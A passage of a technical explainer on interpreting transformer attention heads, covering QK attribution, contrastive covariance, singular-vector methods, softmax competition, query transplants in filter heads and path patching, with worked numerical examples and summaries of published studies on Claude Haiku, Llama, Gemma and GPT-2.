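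Capturing the query does not help with any of the three gaps, because they concern the values and the later layers, and the query affects the head's output only through its row of attention weights. Two heads could have the same query and keys, and therefore the same pattern, while one copies information that determines the answer and the other copies almost nothing.

You can test whether the model used the positions it attended to by replacing a query and checking whether the prediction changes. This tests the whole attention row, because a new query can move attention between many positions at once. Changing the weight or value at a single position is a simpler way to test that position.

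For most purposes, the lengths of the transformed values are worth recording alongside the attention weights. A row over 1,000 positions needs 1,000 lengths per head, and multiplying each length by its weight shows which positions made large contributions. The researcher can then intervene on those positions to test whether the prediction depended on them.

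## How can one find out why a head attended where it did?

Even after an experiment has shown that a prediction depended on a position, a researcher may not know why the head attended there. To find out, the researcher has to split the attention score into parts, because the total doesn't show which properties of the two positions matched. A score of 3 could come from one strong match, several weak ones, or a match worth 5 and a mismatch worth −2. The attention weight would be the same in each case, but a small change to the text could affect it very differently.

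### QK attribution

The score x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / √d_head is bilinear, which means it is linear in x_i when x_j is fixed, and vice versa. So if we can write both residual streams as sums, we can multiply out the product, just as (a + b)(c + d) becomes ac + ad + bc + bd.

The sums usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and people label it by looking at the texts on which it is most active. At the query position, the sum is

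x_i = Σ_a f_a d_a + b + e_i

where d_a is the direction of feature a, f_a is how strongly it is active, b is a constant bias and e_i is the error, the part of x_i that the SAE fails to reproduce. At the key position, it is x_j = Σ_c g_c d_c + b + e_j. Substituting both into the score gives

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_c f_a g_c M_ac + (terms containing b, e_i or e_j)

M_ac = d_a^T W_Q^T W_K d_c / √d_head

This is the QK attribution that Luger and colleagues applied to the rhyme-matching head. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5 and lists the terms by size, with a description of each feature. M_ac depends only on the model's weights and the two features, while f_a and g_c depend on the text. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 feature pairs. Including the bias and error on each side gives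 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms, which add up exactly to the score.

If the model normalises the residual stream before computing queries and keys, the researcher first has to approximate the normalisation with a linear function. With rotary encoding, the matrix between the two features also includes a rotation that depends on how far apart their positions are. The reparameterisations that change a query's coordinates don't change any of the terms, because each term is a dot product between part of the query and part of the key.

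For example, suppose two features are active at the end of "The Colosseum is in the city of" and two at the final token of "Colosseum". The table shows each feature's activation in brackets. The bias and errors are zero to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Key: landmark (3) | Key: end of a long word (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: city name comes next (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 3.4 |
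| Query: English sentence (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 | 1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The score is 3.0, and most of it comes from the match between the query feature for needing a city and the key feature for landmarks. The researcher can test this explanation by removing the landmark feature from the key, which should reduce the score to 0.6.

The effects of removing a query feature and a key feature can't always be added together. Removing "city name comes next" from the query lowers the score by 3.4, and removing "landmark" from the key lowers it by 2.4. Removing both lowers it by 2.8 rather than 5.8, because the pair contributes 3.0 to the score and removing either feature eliminates that contribution, so the sum counts it twice.

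### Why Claude completes "Aunt" with "Sally"

Attribution graphs show how features in a model influence each other on one prompt, but they treated the attention patterns as fixed. Kamath and colleagues developed QK attribution to fill this gap. For example, given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude Haiku 3.5 continues with "Sally". The graph for this prompt had a strong connection from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", which means that the model copied the name because it attended to it, but the graph didn't explain why the model attended to it.

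To explain the attention, Kamath and colleagues first had to find the heads that carried this connection. For a feature s at the attended position j and a feature t at position i, they calculate each head's share as

f_s f_t (d_t^T W_O W_V d_s) A_ij

The part in brackets measures how much the head's OV circuit turns one feature into the other. A head that attends strongly but copies something irrelevant gets a small share, so this step corrects for part of the gap between attention and use.

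The heads with large shares combined a match that favoured any name with one that favoured the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where these heads computed their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. To get this result, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

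This explanation depends on an earlier step, since nothing about the word "Sally" marks it as an aunt's name. Other heads attend from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt" and copy that information. Their scores came mostly from a "first name" feature in the query and a "title before a name" feature in the key, which is also active on words such as "Mr.". The attributions suggest that these heads also respond to what the tokens are, though someone looking at the attention pattern might have called them previous-token heads. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which probably matters too. If a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title.

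One label may not be enough to describe a match. For example, when the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". "Mary" in the query matches "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" in the query matches the same feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak, so the head makes at least two separate comparisons, which here favour the same token. The constant part of the query also interacts with general name features, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

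Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). When Kamath and colleagues suppressed "opposite" features in the queries of the relevant heads, the model began to predict words such as "faible" (weak) instead. Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) explains an attention edge in a different model, which was further trained to attend to fewer positions. The query features there also included one for opposition or contrast, and the heads turned information about "large" into information about "small".

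### Concordance and discordance heads

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". It answered "No" when they changed "yellow" to "red". They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but didn't find clear evidence of this.

In both prompts, features on "banana" fed into the features that determined the answer. These input features differed a little between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. The difference was in which heads carried the information from "banana" to the colour word. One group, the concordance heads, carried it when the statement was true, and another, the discordance heads, carried it when the statement was false. QK attribution showed how the colour in the query affected each group's score for "banana":

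| Colour in the query | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Red | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed only the input from which these heads compute their queries on the yellow prompt, adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less from "yellow" to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The prompt still contained "yellow", and other parts of the model still received the original input.

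This is strong evidence that the colour features helped determine where the heads attended. Overwriting the attention patterns could have changed the answer too, but it wouldn't have shown that colour was the reason for the original patterns. The experiment also shows that these heads' attention affected the output, which QK attribution alone can't show.

Kamath and colleagues had to change the concordance heads more to turn "No" into "Yes" than they had to change the discordance heads to turn "Yes" into "No". They suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, so the model accepts it only if they all find a match, and one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Scaling up the output of a single head of either type could still flip the answer.

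The same heads also responded to sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, a query feature at "23" for numbers five apart interacted with the feature for "5", which raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered those of the discordance heads. Replacing 5 with 6 reversed both effects. It is still unclear how many kinds of statement these heads can check.

### The answer-selection head

Multiple-choice questions raise the same issue as "Sally", because the important step is choosing which option to attend to. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended and gave it three options, of which B, 1945, was correct. The constant part of the query made the relevant heads generally tend to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. A query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency. To test this explanation, they suppressed the "correct answer"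 features on option B and added them to A or C, and they report that the results supported it.

Luger and colleagues later used their HeadVis tool to find out whether one of these heads does anything besides answering multiple-choice questions. Plots of its query vectors had not answered this, but the attributions were more informative. On each text they examined, the head copied content from the attended token. Its attention score came from a key feature that marked some content as relevant and a query feature that indicated the model was about to produce content of that type. This happened with sentiment labels and speakers in a dialogue as well as answer options.

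The features differed each time. The query feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key feature for sentiment, so the head could have been doing several unrelated things that looked alike. Luger and colleagues therefore multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest were mostly about other kinds of relevant content, even though they were almost perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. When the researchers did the same for the years behaviour of the line-width head, all the closest features were about years.

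Luger and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the closest features, but cosines between keys depend on the head's arbitrary coordinates. A more robust test would compare the scores these features get when paired with a range of query features. Their best guess is that the head has one general function, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to predict what the head will do on a new text.

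### A head that attends to the odd one out

Luger and colleagues at first struggled to explain the head that attends between places and people. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In a sentence they wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all of them were in one country, though one was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

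To explain this, they recorded the head's query for each country and its key for each city in short separate sentences. They then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. The table gives the mean cosines.

| Comparison | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country query and keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country query and keys of other cities | +0.01 |

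A country and its cities are somewhat similar in the residual stream, but the head's query and key weights map them to queries and keys with a negative cosine. The exact value of −0.47 depends on the head's coordinates, but the sign of each cosine between a query and a key doesn't, because changing the coordinates leaves their dot product the same.

The cosines suggest that the foreign city doesn't match the country particularly well. It stands out because the other cities have negative scores. Suppose the foreign city scores 0 and the four others score −2. If we ignore the rest of the sentence, the foreign city gets

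1 / (1 + 4 × exp(−2)) = 0.65

of the attention. A researcher who split only the foreign city's score into feature pairs might find nothing important, because the explanation lies in the scores of the other four.

In a passage of ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest term in the QK attribution paired an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query with a "Zambian" feature in the key. The key at "a" contained this feature because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "Chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity mentioned earlier in the passage, and written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a".

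Luger and colleagues tested this by replacing the country and measuring the attention to "a":

| Word at the query position | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Zambia and Lusaka greatly reduced the attention, as expected if the head avoids attending between things that belong together. But a typical other country also gave a much lower weight than Ivory Coast, so being a different country explains only part of the 0.87. Luger and colleagues also think they have found one part of what this head does with places.

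### Contrastive covariance

QK attribution needs a trained dictionary of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method. The researcher starts with a property they suspect the head is matching, then finds the directions in the query and key vectors that carry it.

The researcher collects many queries and pairs each with two keys. One key, k⁺, has the same value of the property as the query, and the other, k⁻, has a different value. Everything else about the two keys should be the same. The contrastive covariance is then

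ΔC = average of q (k⁺)^T − average of q (k⁻)^T

For example, suppose queries and keys have two coordinates. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for round and −1 for square. We want to isolate colour, and the shapes of the query and keys are independent. The colour coordinates of q and k⁺ always agree, so their average product is 1. For q and k⁻ they always disagree, so it is −1. The other products average to zero. The difference is

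ΔC = [2, 0; 0, 0]

which has a single nonzero entry, where the first query coordinate meets the first key coordinate. In a real head, the property is rarely lined up with one coordinate. Lee and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and gives the strength of each pair. They count how many pairs account for 99% of the sum of the squared strengths and call this number the rank of the property.

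Lee and colleagues tested the method on a single attention head they had trained. The head had to find one of 16 items by matching two hidden properties and then report the item's label. The number of dimensions of each property was known in advance, and the method recovered it correctly when both properties fitted into the head's 8 or 16 dimensions. They then swapped the parts of two keys that lay in the recovered directions. Doing this for both properties moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one, while swapping the parts in random directions moved much less.

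The method fails when the properties together need more dimensions than the head has. If each of two properties needs five dimensions and the head has eight, the model has to fit ten dimensions into eight, so the directions for the two properties overlap, which is known as superposition. The method then recovers the wrong ranks, and a direction that appears to represent one property also carries part of the other. The random comparison also becomes less useful as the properties fill the head, because swapping that many directions replaces nearly the whole key.

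#### Results on language models

Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In Llama, they first looked at filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank 1. Swapping the keys' components in these five directions moved much more attention from one category to another than swapping five random directions did. Some attention didn't move, so these heads must also use information outside those five directions.

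Lee and colleagues then used prompts that put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked which box held a particular object, such as the jam. A head could find the box by using the jam's place in the order of objects or by matching the word "jam". They isolated order by shuffling the objects while always asking about the same one, and isolated identity by changing which object the question asked about. The order part usually had rank 2 or 3, and the identity part 9 or 10. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. They ran the same interventions on Qwen.

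Once they had the directions, they could also split up a recorded query:

q = q_order + q_identity + q_rest

Multiplying each part of the query by the keys and dividing by √d_head gives three sets of scores that add up to the original ones. In one example, the order part wrongly favoured one box and the identity part another, which was hard to see in the final attention pattern. A large contribution from q_rest means that the two properties leave much of the scores unexplained.

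The split between order and identity isn't unique. If their directions overlap, the overlap counts toward whichever the researcher removes first. Lee and colleagues removed order first because it has fewer dimensions. The split also depends on the head's coordinates, because it uses perpendicular projection and a reparameterisation can change which directions are perpendicular. For the same reason, a reparameterisation can change the number of directions needed to reach 99%, although it can't change the exact rank of ΔC. The swapping experiments depend on the coordinates in a similar way, so repeating them in another equivalent set would be useful.

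### Methods that need fewer labels in advance

Contrastive covariance can't find a property that nobody thought to test. One way round this is to use the head's own weights. Singular value decomposition splits the merged matrix W_Q^T W_K into pairs of directions in the residual stream, u_k for the query side and v_k for the key side, with strengths σ_k. The score becomes

s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j) / √d_head

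This sum has at most d_head terms, and it doesn't depend on the coordinates of the queries and keys, because the merged matrix doesn't. But a pair of directions may not correspond to anything a person could describe. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) shows that the directions match features in a small model whose features are known, and proves that this should happen under certain conditions.

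Franco and colleagues couldn't check this directly in real language models, so they tested a consequence. If a head matches only a few features on a given text, and these line up with its singular vectors, a few terms should account for most of the score. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four terms were typically enough for heads that help choose the right name in a sentence. When they rotated the singular vectors at random, the scores were no longer concentrated in a few terms. Their method stops counting once the chosen terms reach the total, which can make a score look simpler than it is. With terms of 5, 4, −3 and −3, the total is 3, so the count is 1 because the 5 alone exceeds the total, even though all four terms are large.

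A bilinear sparse dictionary has one set of features for queries and one for keys, trained together so that their combined scores reproduce a head's attention pattern. A learned mask can then remove the feature pairs that hardly affect the pattern. A standard SAE, by contrast, is trained to reproduce the whole residual stream, including information the head doesn't use. Unlike contrastive covariance, the bilinear method doesn't require the researcher to name a property beforehand, but the researcher has to train a new dictionary and interpret its features.

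Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tried a stricter version in which each query feature interacts with only one key feature. Some of the pairs were easy to interpret, such as one for induction on surnames. But with one direction per feature, they struggled to reproduce the real attention patterns accurately without using many features at once. In almost every variant, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reproduced attention, even when they added more features. They present these results as preliminary and suspect that some matches need features with several dimensions. Lee and colleagues' finding that object identity has rank 9 or 10 is consistent with this.

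| Method | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | A trained dictionary of features | Anything left in the error terms |
| Contrastive covariance | A suspected property and matched examples | Properties that nobody tests |
| Singular vectors | The head's weights | Matches that don't line up with single directions |
| Bilinear sparse dictionary | A new dictionary trained on attention | Patterns that a few features can't reproduce |

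### Competition between positions

Splitting a score into feature pairs doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. In the Colosseum example, the same feature pairs with the same score of 3.0 give a weight of 0.88 if the only other position scores 1, but 0.12 if that position scores 5.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found examples of this competition in GPT-2 small. One feature in a head's output was active at the end of web addresses, when the head attended from "com" to "://". If "twitter" also appeared in the text, it drew attention away from "://" and weakened the output feature. An explanation of the edge from "com" to "://" would leave out "twitter". When Friedman and colleagues inserted such distracting words into other texts,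 the output features became weaker with each added copy.

Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for every position, which gives them the information needed to find these effects, but they don't yet have an automatic way to pick out the important ones. Luger and colleagues also studied one edge at a time and note that they would have missed any rule that depends on competition, such as attending to A if it is present and otherwise to B.

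One solution is to explain the difference between two scores. Since s_ij − s_im is the logarithm of A_ij / A_im, splitting this difference into feature pairs gives an exact account of why the head attended more to position j than to position m. To compare j with all the others, Franco and colleagues subtract the average of the other scores and call the result relative attention. In the example with the foreign city, the score of 0 becomes 0 − (−2) = 2, and the attribution now includes the mismatches that lowered the scores of the other cities.

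Relative attention can make terms appear important when they had almost no effect on the head's output. For example, if one of the other scores falls from −10 to −20, the attention weights hardly change, but the average score does. Comparing the attended position with the two or three other positions that have the highest scores avoids most of this problem.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) instead applies softmax to the scores between features to estimate which key feature would receive the most attention from a given query feature. This helps describe a head in general, but a real text contains only some of those features, and each position combines several.

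Competition between tokens matters less in some heads. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that spread their attention broadly. The heads' softmax totals were similar enough across ordinary texts to treat as constant, so a token's own score nearly determined its weight. Computer code was an exception, giving unusual totals in some of the heads.

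### Imperfect features and error terms

SAEs also don't reproduce the residual stream perfectly, which limits how much of the score an attribution can explain. Errors in both the query and the key matter. Suppose the features give a query and a key that point in the right directions but are only 80% as long as the real ones. The feature pairs then account for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score, and terms involving an error account for the other 36%. In the World War II example, Kamath and colleagues wanted to trace how the "correct answer" feature arose on "1945", but they had to stop because errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

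The labels can also be misleading. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the dictionary size, so researchers inspect only the strongest ones. Friedman and colleagues tried to predict a head's output features from simple rules that each used one query feature and one key feature. The rules worked fairly well in early layers, but later layers required more rules and the predictions were less accurate. This could be because the SAE features were unsuitable, or because attention in later layers depends on combinations that no single pair describes.

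The best way to check an attribution is to intervene, as with the banana prompt. If the attribution assigns most of the attention score to one pair of features, changing either feature only in the input to that head's query or key should change the attention weight in the predicted direction. If it doesn't, the feature's label may be wrong, or another position's score may have changed too.

### What to record

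QK attribution needs the residual streams at both positions, the head's query and key weights, and a way to split the residual streams into features. A stored query isn't enough, because a score also requires a key and because the query doesn't determine the query-side features. The query has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so many different combinations of features give the same query. Contrastive covariance works directly with queries, but it also needs keys and many examples to find the directions.

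If a researcher expects to ask why heads attended where they did, it is better to save the residual stream at the input to the attention layer than the queries. With that vector for each position and the model's weights, the researcher can recompute every query, key and value in the layer. Saving the residual stream does not necessarily take more space. In GPT-3, the queries of all the heads in one layer total 12,288 numbers per position, the same as the residual stream.

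## What does moving a query into another context reveal?

A feature-level explanation of an attention score covers one pair of positions in one text. To find out whether a head would attend to the same kind of thing in another text, a researcher can save its query from the first text and insert it while the model runs on the second. Copying the attention row instead of the query gives a different result whenever the tokens are in different places.

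### Copying a row and copying a query

Suppose a model reads a list and then a question, and one head at the last position attends to the item that answers the question. In one prompt, the list is "bus, peach, phone, pen" and the question asks for the fruit. In another, the list is "scooter, watch, lamp, plum" and the question asks for the vehicle.

Let d_head be 4. The first coordinate of an item's key is 1 for a fruit, the second is 1 for a vehicle, and all other coordinates are 0. The head's query is (8, 0, 0, 0) when the question asks for a fruit and (0, 8, 0, 0) when it asks for a vehicle. A matching item then scores 8/2 = 4 and the others score 0. If we ignore the rest of the prompt, the match gets exp(4) / (exp(4) + 3) = 0.948 of the attention, and the other three items get 0.017 each. The table shows the head's attention on the second list.

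| | scooter | watch | lamp | plum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified run | 0.948 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Row copied from the first list | 0.017 | 0.948 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Query copied from the first list | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.948 |

The copied attention row puts its weight on the second item because the peach was second in the first list, but the second item in the new list is a watch. The copied query is compared with the new keys, so it puts its weight on the plum, which is fourth. If the second list had seven items, the copied row would have too few entries, but the query would still work. Parts of the query that had no effect on the first list can also affect attention on the second, because the keys are different.

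Copying attention rows from one run to another makes sense when the positions correspond. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) tests whether earlier attention layers influence an answer by changing where certain later heads attend. The experimenters patch an earlier layer, record the later heads' rows at the final token, and write only those rows into an unpatched run on the same prompt, so every weight still belongs to the right token. They also do the reverse, keeping the patch but holding the rows at their original values. They conclude that the rows carry the earlier layers' influence.

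Researchers sometimes want to control which position a head attends to. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers add a concept to the model's activations at one position, then make selected heads put all their attention on the token after a different position. They then record which of the two positions the model reports. Using a query to control attention would be less direct, because they would first have to find one that matches the chosen token best.

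### Filter heads in Llama-70B

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ran the query version of this experiment on real models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. A typical prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, asks for the fruit, and ends with "Answer:". At the final colon, certain heads in the middle layers attend to the item that meets the condition, in this case the peach. The researchers call these filter heads, after the programming function that returns the items in a list that meet a condition.

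The basic experiment has three runs:

- In the source run, the model reads one list and question, and the experimenters save a head's query at the last token.
- In the destination run, it reads a list with no items in common and a question with a different condition.
- In the patched run, it reads the destination prompt again, but with the saved query in place of the head's own.

The destination list always includes a target, an item that satisfies the source question. The target differs from the correct answers to both prompts, so the model can't produce it by repeating the source answer. In one example, head 19 of layer 35 attended to the vehicle in the destination run and to the fruit in the patched run.

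Replacing one head's query was often too weak to change the model's answer, because the other filter heads still had their original queries. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore learned which heads to patch together. Each head has a mask value m of 0 or 1, and its query at the last token becomes

q = m q_source + (1 − m) q_destination

The mask was trained on 1,024 examples to raise the target's logit and lower the other items' logits, with a penalty for selecting many heads. For questions about object categories, the mask selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. When patched alone, the strongest head raised the target's logit by 3.5 on average, and the next by 1.4. Many had effects below 0.1.

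The mask did not depend on where the heads attended, but the selected heads' combined attention still fell on the matching items. When the same number of heads was chosen by how much more they attended to the matching item than to any other, their queries had less influence on the answer. Attention patterns are therefore an imperfect guide to which queries are worth moving.

Sen Sharma and colleagues measure that influence with a causality score, the fraction of prompt pairs for which, after patching the selected heads, the model gives the target a higher probability than any other item in the destination list. They tested 512 pairs for most conditions, using only prompts that the model answered correctly without patching. The table gives results for the same 79 heads.

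| Condition in the question | Causality score | Average rise in the target's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 | 9.03 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 | 7.33 |
| Landmark's country | 0.576 | 7.02 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 5.04 |
| Rhyme | 0.041 | 0.65 |

The same number of randomly chosen heads scored 0.00 on object categories. The score for professions is more impressive because the mask was not trained on that condition.

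Because the mask was trained on object categories, the failure on rhymes shows only that these 79 heads don't select words by sound. Other heads might, and the earlier work with HeadVis found at least one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes.

A transplant can also fail because the new keys lack the necessary information. Starting the prompt with an instruction to recall the people's nationalities raised the score for nationality from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar instruction raised the score for landmarks from 0.576 to 0.670. Sen Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that filter heads work better when the relevant facts are already in the items' residual streams.

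The method also works across languages and models. In Gemma 2 27B, queries moved between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai prompts scored between 0.76 and 0.85. On object categories within English, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.826 and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.856. In Llama-70B, the score stayed near 0.8 with seven wrong items in the list.

### Lists without an answer

These results don't show whether the query represents "fruit" or a particular fruit. If the source answer was a plum, a query that represented "plum" might still match an apple better than a watch. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with source lists in which no item satisfied the condition. The causality score was still 0.80, with 410 successes in 512 pairs.

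The query most clearly provides information that the pattern lacks when nothing in the source list matches the question. Suppose the source list in our example were "watch, phone, pen, lamp". All four keys would be zero, so each item would get a weight of 0.25 whether the question asked for a fruit or a vehicle. But in the next list, the query for fruit would still select the plum, and the query for vehicles would select the scooter.

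### Adding queries and swapping keys

Since scores are linear in the query, adding two queries adds their scores. In the example, the two queries sum to (8, 8, 0, 0), which gives the scooter and the plum a score of 4 and 0.491 of the attention each. The combined query works like the condition "fruit or vehicle".

Sen Sharma and colleagues added queries from two source prompts and moved the sum into a third prompt that asked for something else. The model chose the item that satisfied one of the two source conditions in 334 of 512 cases, a causality score of 0.65. Each destination list contained only one such item, so the test doesn't show that the summed query has every property of a logical "or". Because the scores add, an item that satisfied both conditions would score higher than an item that satisfied only one, whereas a logical "or" treats them the same.

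They also tested the keys. After moving the source query into the destination run, they swapped the target's key with that of an item that satisfied neither question. In our example, this would give the lamp the plum's key and the plum the lamp's. The head should now attend to the lamp, and since the values stay where they were, it should copy information about a lamp. The model chose the item with the target's key in 432 of 552 cases (0.783). Together with the query transplant, this is good evidence that the query specifies the condition and the keys specify which items meet it. The key-swap test used only single-token items.

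Moving queries shows that they can redirect the model, but not that the model normally needs the filter heads. To test whether it does, Sen Sharma and colleagues changed the heads' attention patterns so that the last token could read only from the marker at the start of the text. Doing this in the 79 filter heads reduced accuracy on object categories from 100% to 22.5%. With 79 random heads, accuracy was 99.6%.

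The heads matter less for some other tasks. After similar ablations of the heads selected for each task, the model still counted matching items correctly in 89.8% of cases and detected whether any item matched in 98.6%. These tasks also require comparing items with a condition, but they seem to rely largely on other mechanisms.

### When the question comes before the list

All of the Llama scores so far come from prompts in which the question follows the list. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question first in both prompts, the causality score fell almost to zero, even though the model answered 99.32% of questions correctly with either order. They found the same in Gemma 2 27B, where the scores were:

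| Source of the query | Moved into a prompt with the question last | Moved into a prompt with the question first |
|---|---|---|
| Question last | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question first | 0.190 | 0.055 |

Their explanation is that the causal mask prevents the list's tokens from attending to a question that comes after them, so the model has to compare the items with the condition afterwards. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it processes it and store the result in that item's residual stream. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this result a match flag. At the end, the model only has to find the flagged item.

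In the example, suppose the third coordinate of a key is a flag, set to 1 if the item satisfies the question that came before it. The head could then use the query (0, 0, 8, 0) for every question. As before, it would put 0.948 of its attention on the peach in the first prompt and on the scooter in the second. But moving the query from the first prompt into the second would change nothing, because the flag in the second prompt marks the scooter. A head whose query specifies "fruit" and a head whose query specifies "flagged" could therefore have identical patterns on both prompts, but moving the query would distinguish them.

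This could explain the near-zero score, but Sen Sharma and colleagues don't describe the filter heads' attention patterns for prompts with the question first. Their evidence for flags comes from changing the items' residual streams.

One experiment replaced the residual streams at each item's tokens with those from a neutral text containing the same word. This keeps the word's meaning but removes any record of whether the item satisfies the question. Accuracy fell to 46.09% when the question came first, but only to 96.06% when it came last. The second result shows that the replacement does little general damage.

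In another experiment, they gave a flag to the wrong item. They ran the same list with different questions and took each item's residual streams from one of these runs, choosing the runs so that exactly one item came from a run in which it was the correct answer. They also copied the residual stream at the last two tokens from a source prompt, one layer at a time. When the question came first and they copied an early or middle layer, the model chose the flagged item, even though that item satisfied neither the source nor the destination question. When the question came last, the flag had almost no effect.

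The model doesn't depend entirely on flags, since it was still right 46.09% of the time without them. The queries also keep some of the condition. In Llama-70B, moving queries from prompts with the question first into prompts with the question last gave a score of 0.398. The two mechanisms therefore seem to work in parallel.

The multiple-choice study *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* seems to suggest the opposite. In three Llama 3 models, it found that nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the right answer whether the question or the options came first, and the strongest heads ranked in the same order. The post concludes that the models probably use a similar mechanism in both cases, and that this mechanism can't be a mark of correctness on each option, because when the question comes last, the models process the options before the question.

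The two findings are compatible if the same heads can select an option in more than one way. A head's query could match either the option's content or a flag, and in both cases the head would attend to the right option and copy the same information. The post acknowledges that a list of heads with large direct effects couldn't distinguish these cases. Moving the heads' queries between the post's two prompt formats would be a better test.

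### Patching queries, keys and values separately

Researchers were already treating a head's three inputs separately before the work on filter heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, attend from the last token to earlier names and copy them. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The researchers wanted to know which earlier heads make the name movers attend more to Mary than to John.

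An earlier head can affect a later one through its queries, keys or values. To separate these routes, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. For the route from an earlier head to a name mover's query, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again with the earlier head's output taken from the other version and all other heads held at their original outputs. Save the query that the name mover would compute.
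3. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only the name mover's query with the saved one, and measure how the answer changes.

Moving a whole query into another context, as in the filter head experiments, shows what it does when applied to new keys. Path patching changes only one earlier head's influence on the query, so it shows which earlier heads contributed to the query.

Wang and colleagues found four heads that affected the answer through the name movers' queries. These heads attend mainly to the second "John". When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads therefore direct the name movers' attention away from "John". The researchers call these S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the sentence.

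Other routes mattered elsewhere in the same model:

| Receiving heads | Most important input found | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Query at the last token | Which name to avoid |
| S-inhibition heads | Value at the second "John" | Where "John" first appeared |
| Induction heads | Key at the token after the first "John" | Which token came before it |

In the second and third rows, queries had no significant direct effect on the answer. A researcher who patched only queries would have missed these connections. Wang and colleagues didn't test the name movers' keys and values, because these heads copied names as expected and the keys for "Mary" come from early in the sentence.

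Grouped-query attention makes it harder to patch the keys of a single head. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a model that processes images and text, in which four heads share each set of keys. To patch one head, it recalculates only the scores between that head's query and the image keys from another run, so the other three heads still use the original keys. The method can also replace the values while keeping the attention weights, so the same pattern copies different information.

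### Queries that contain positions

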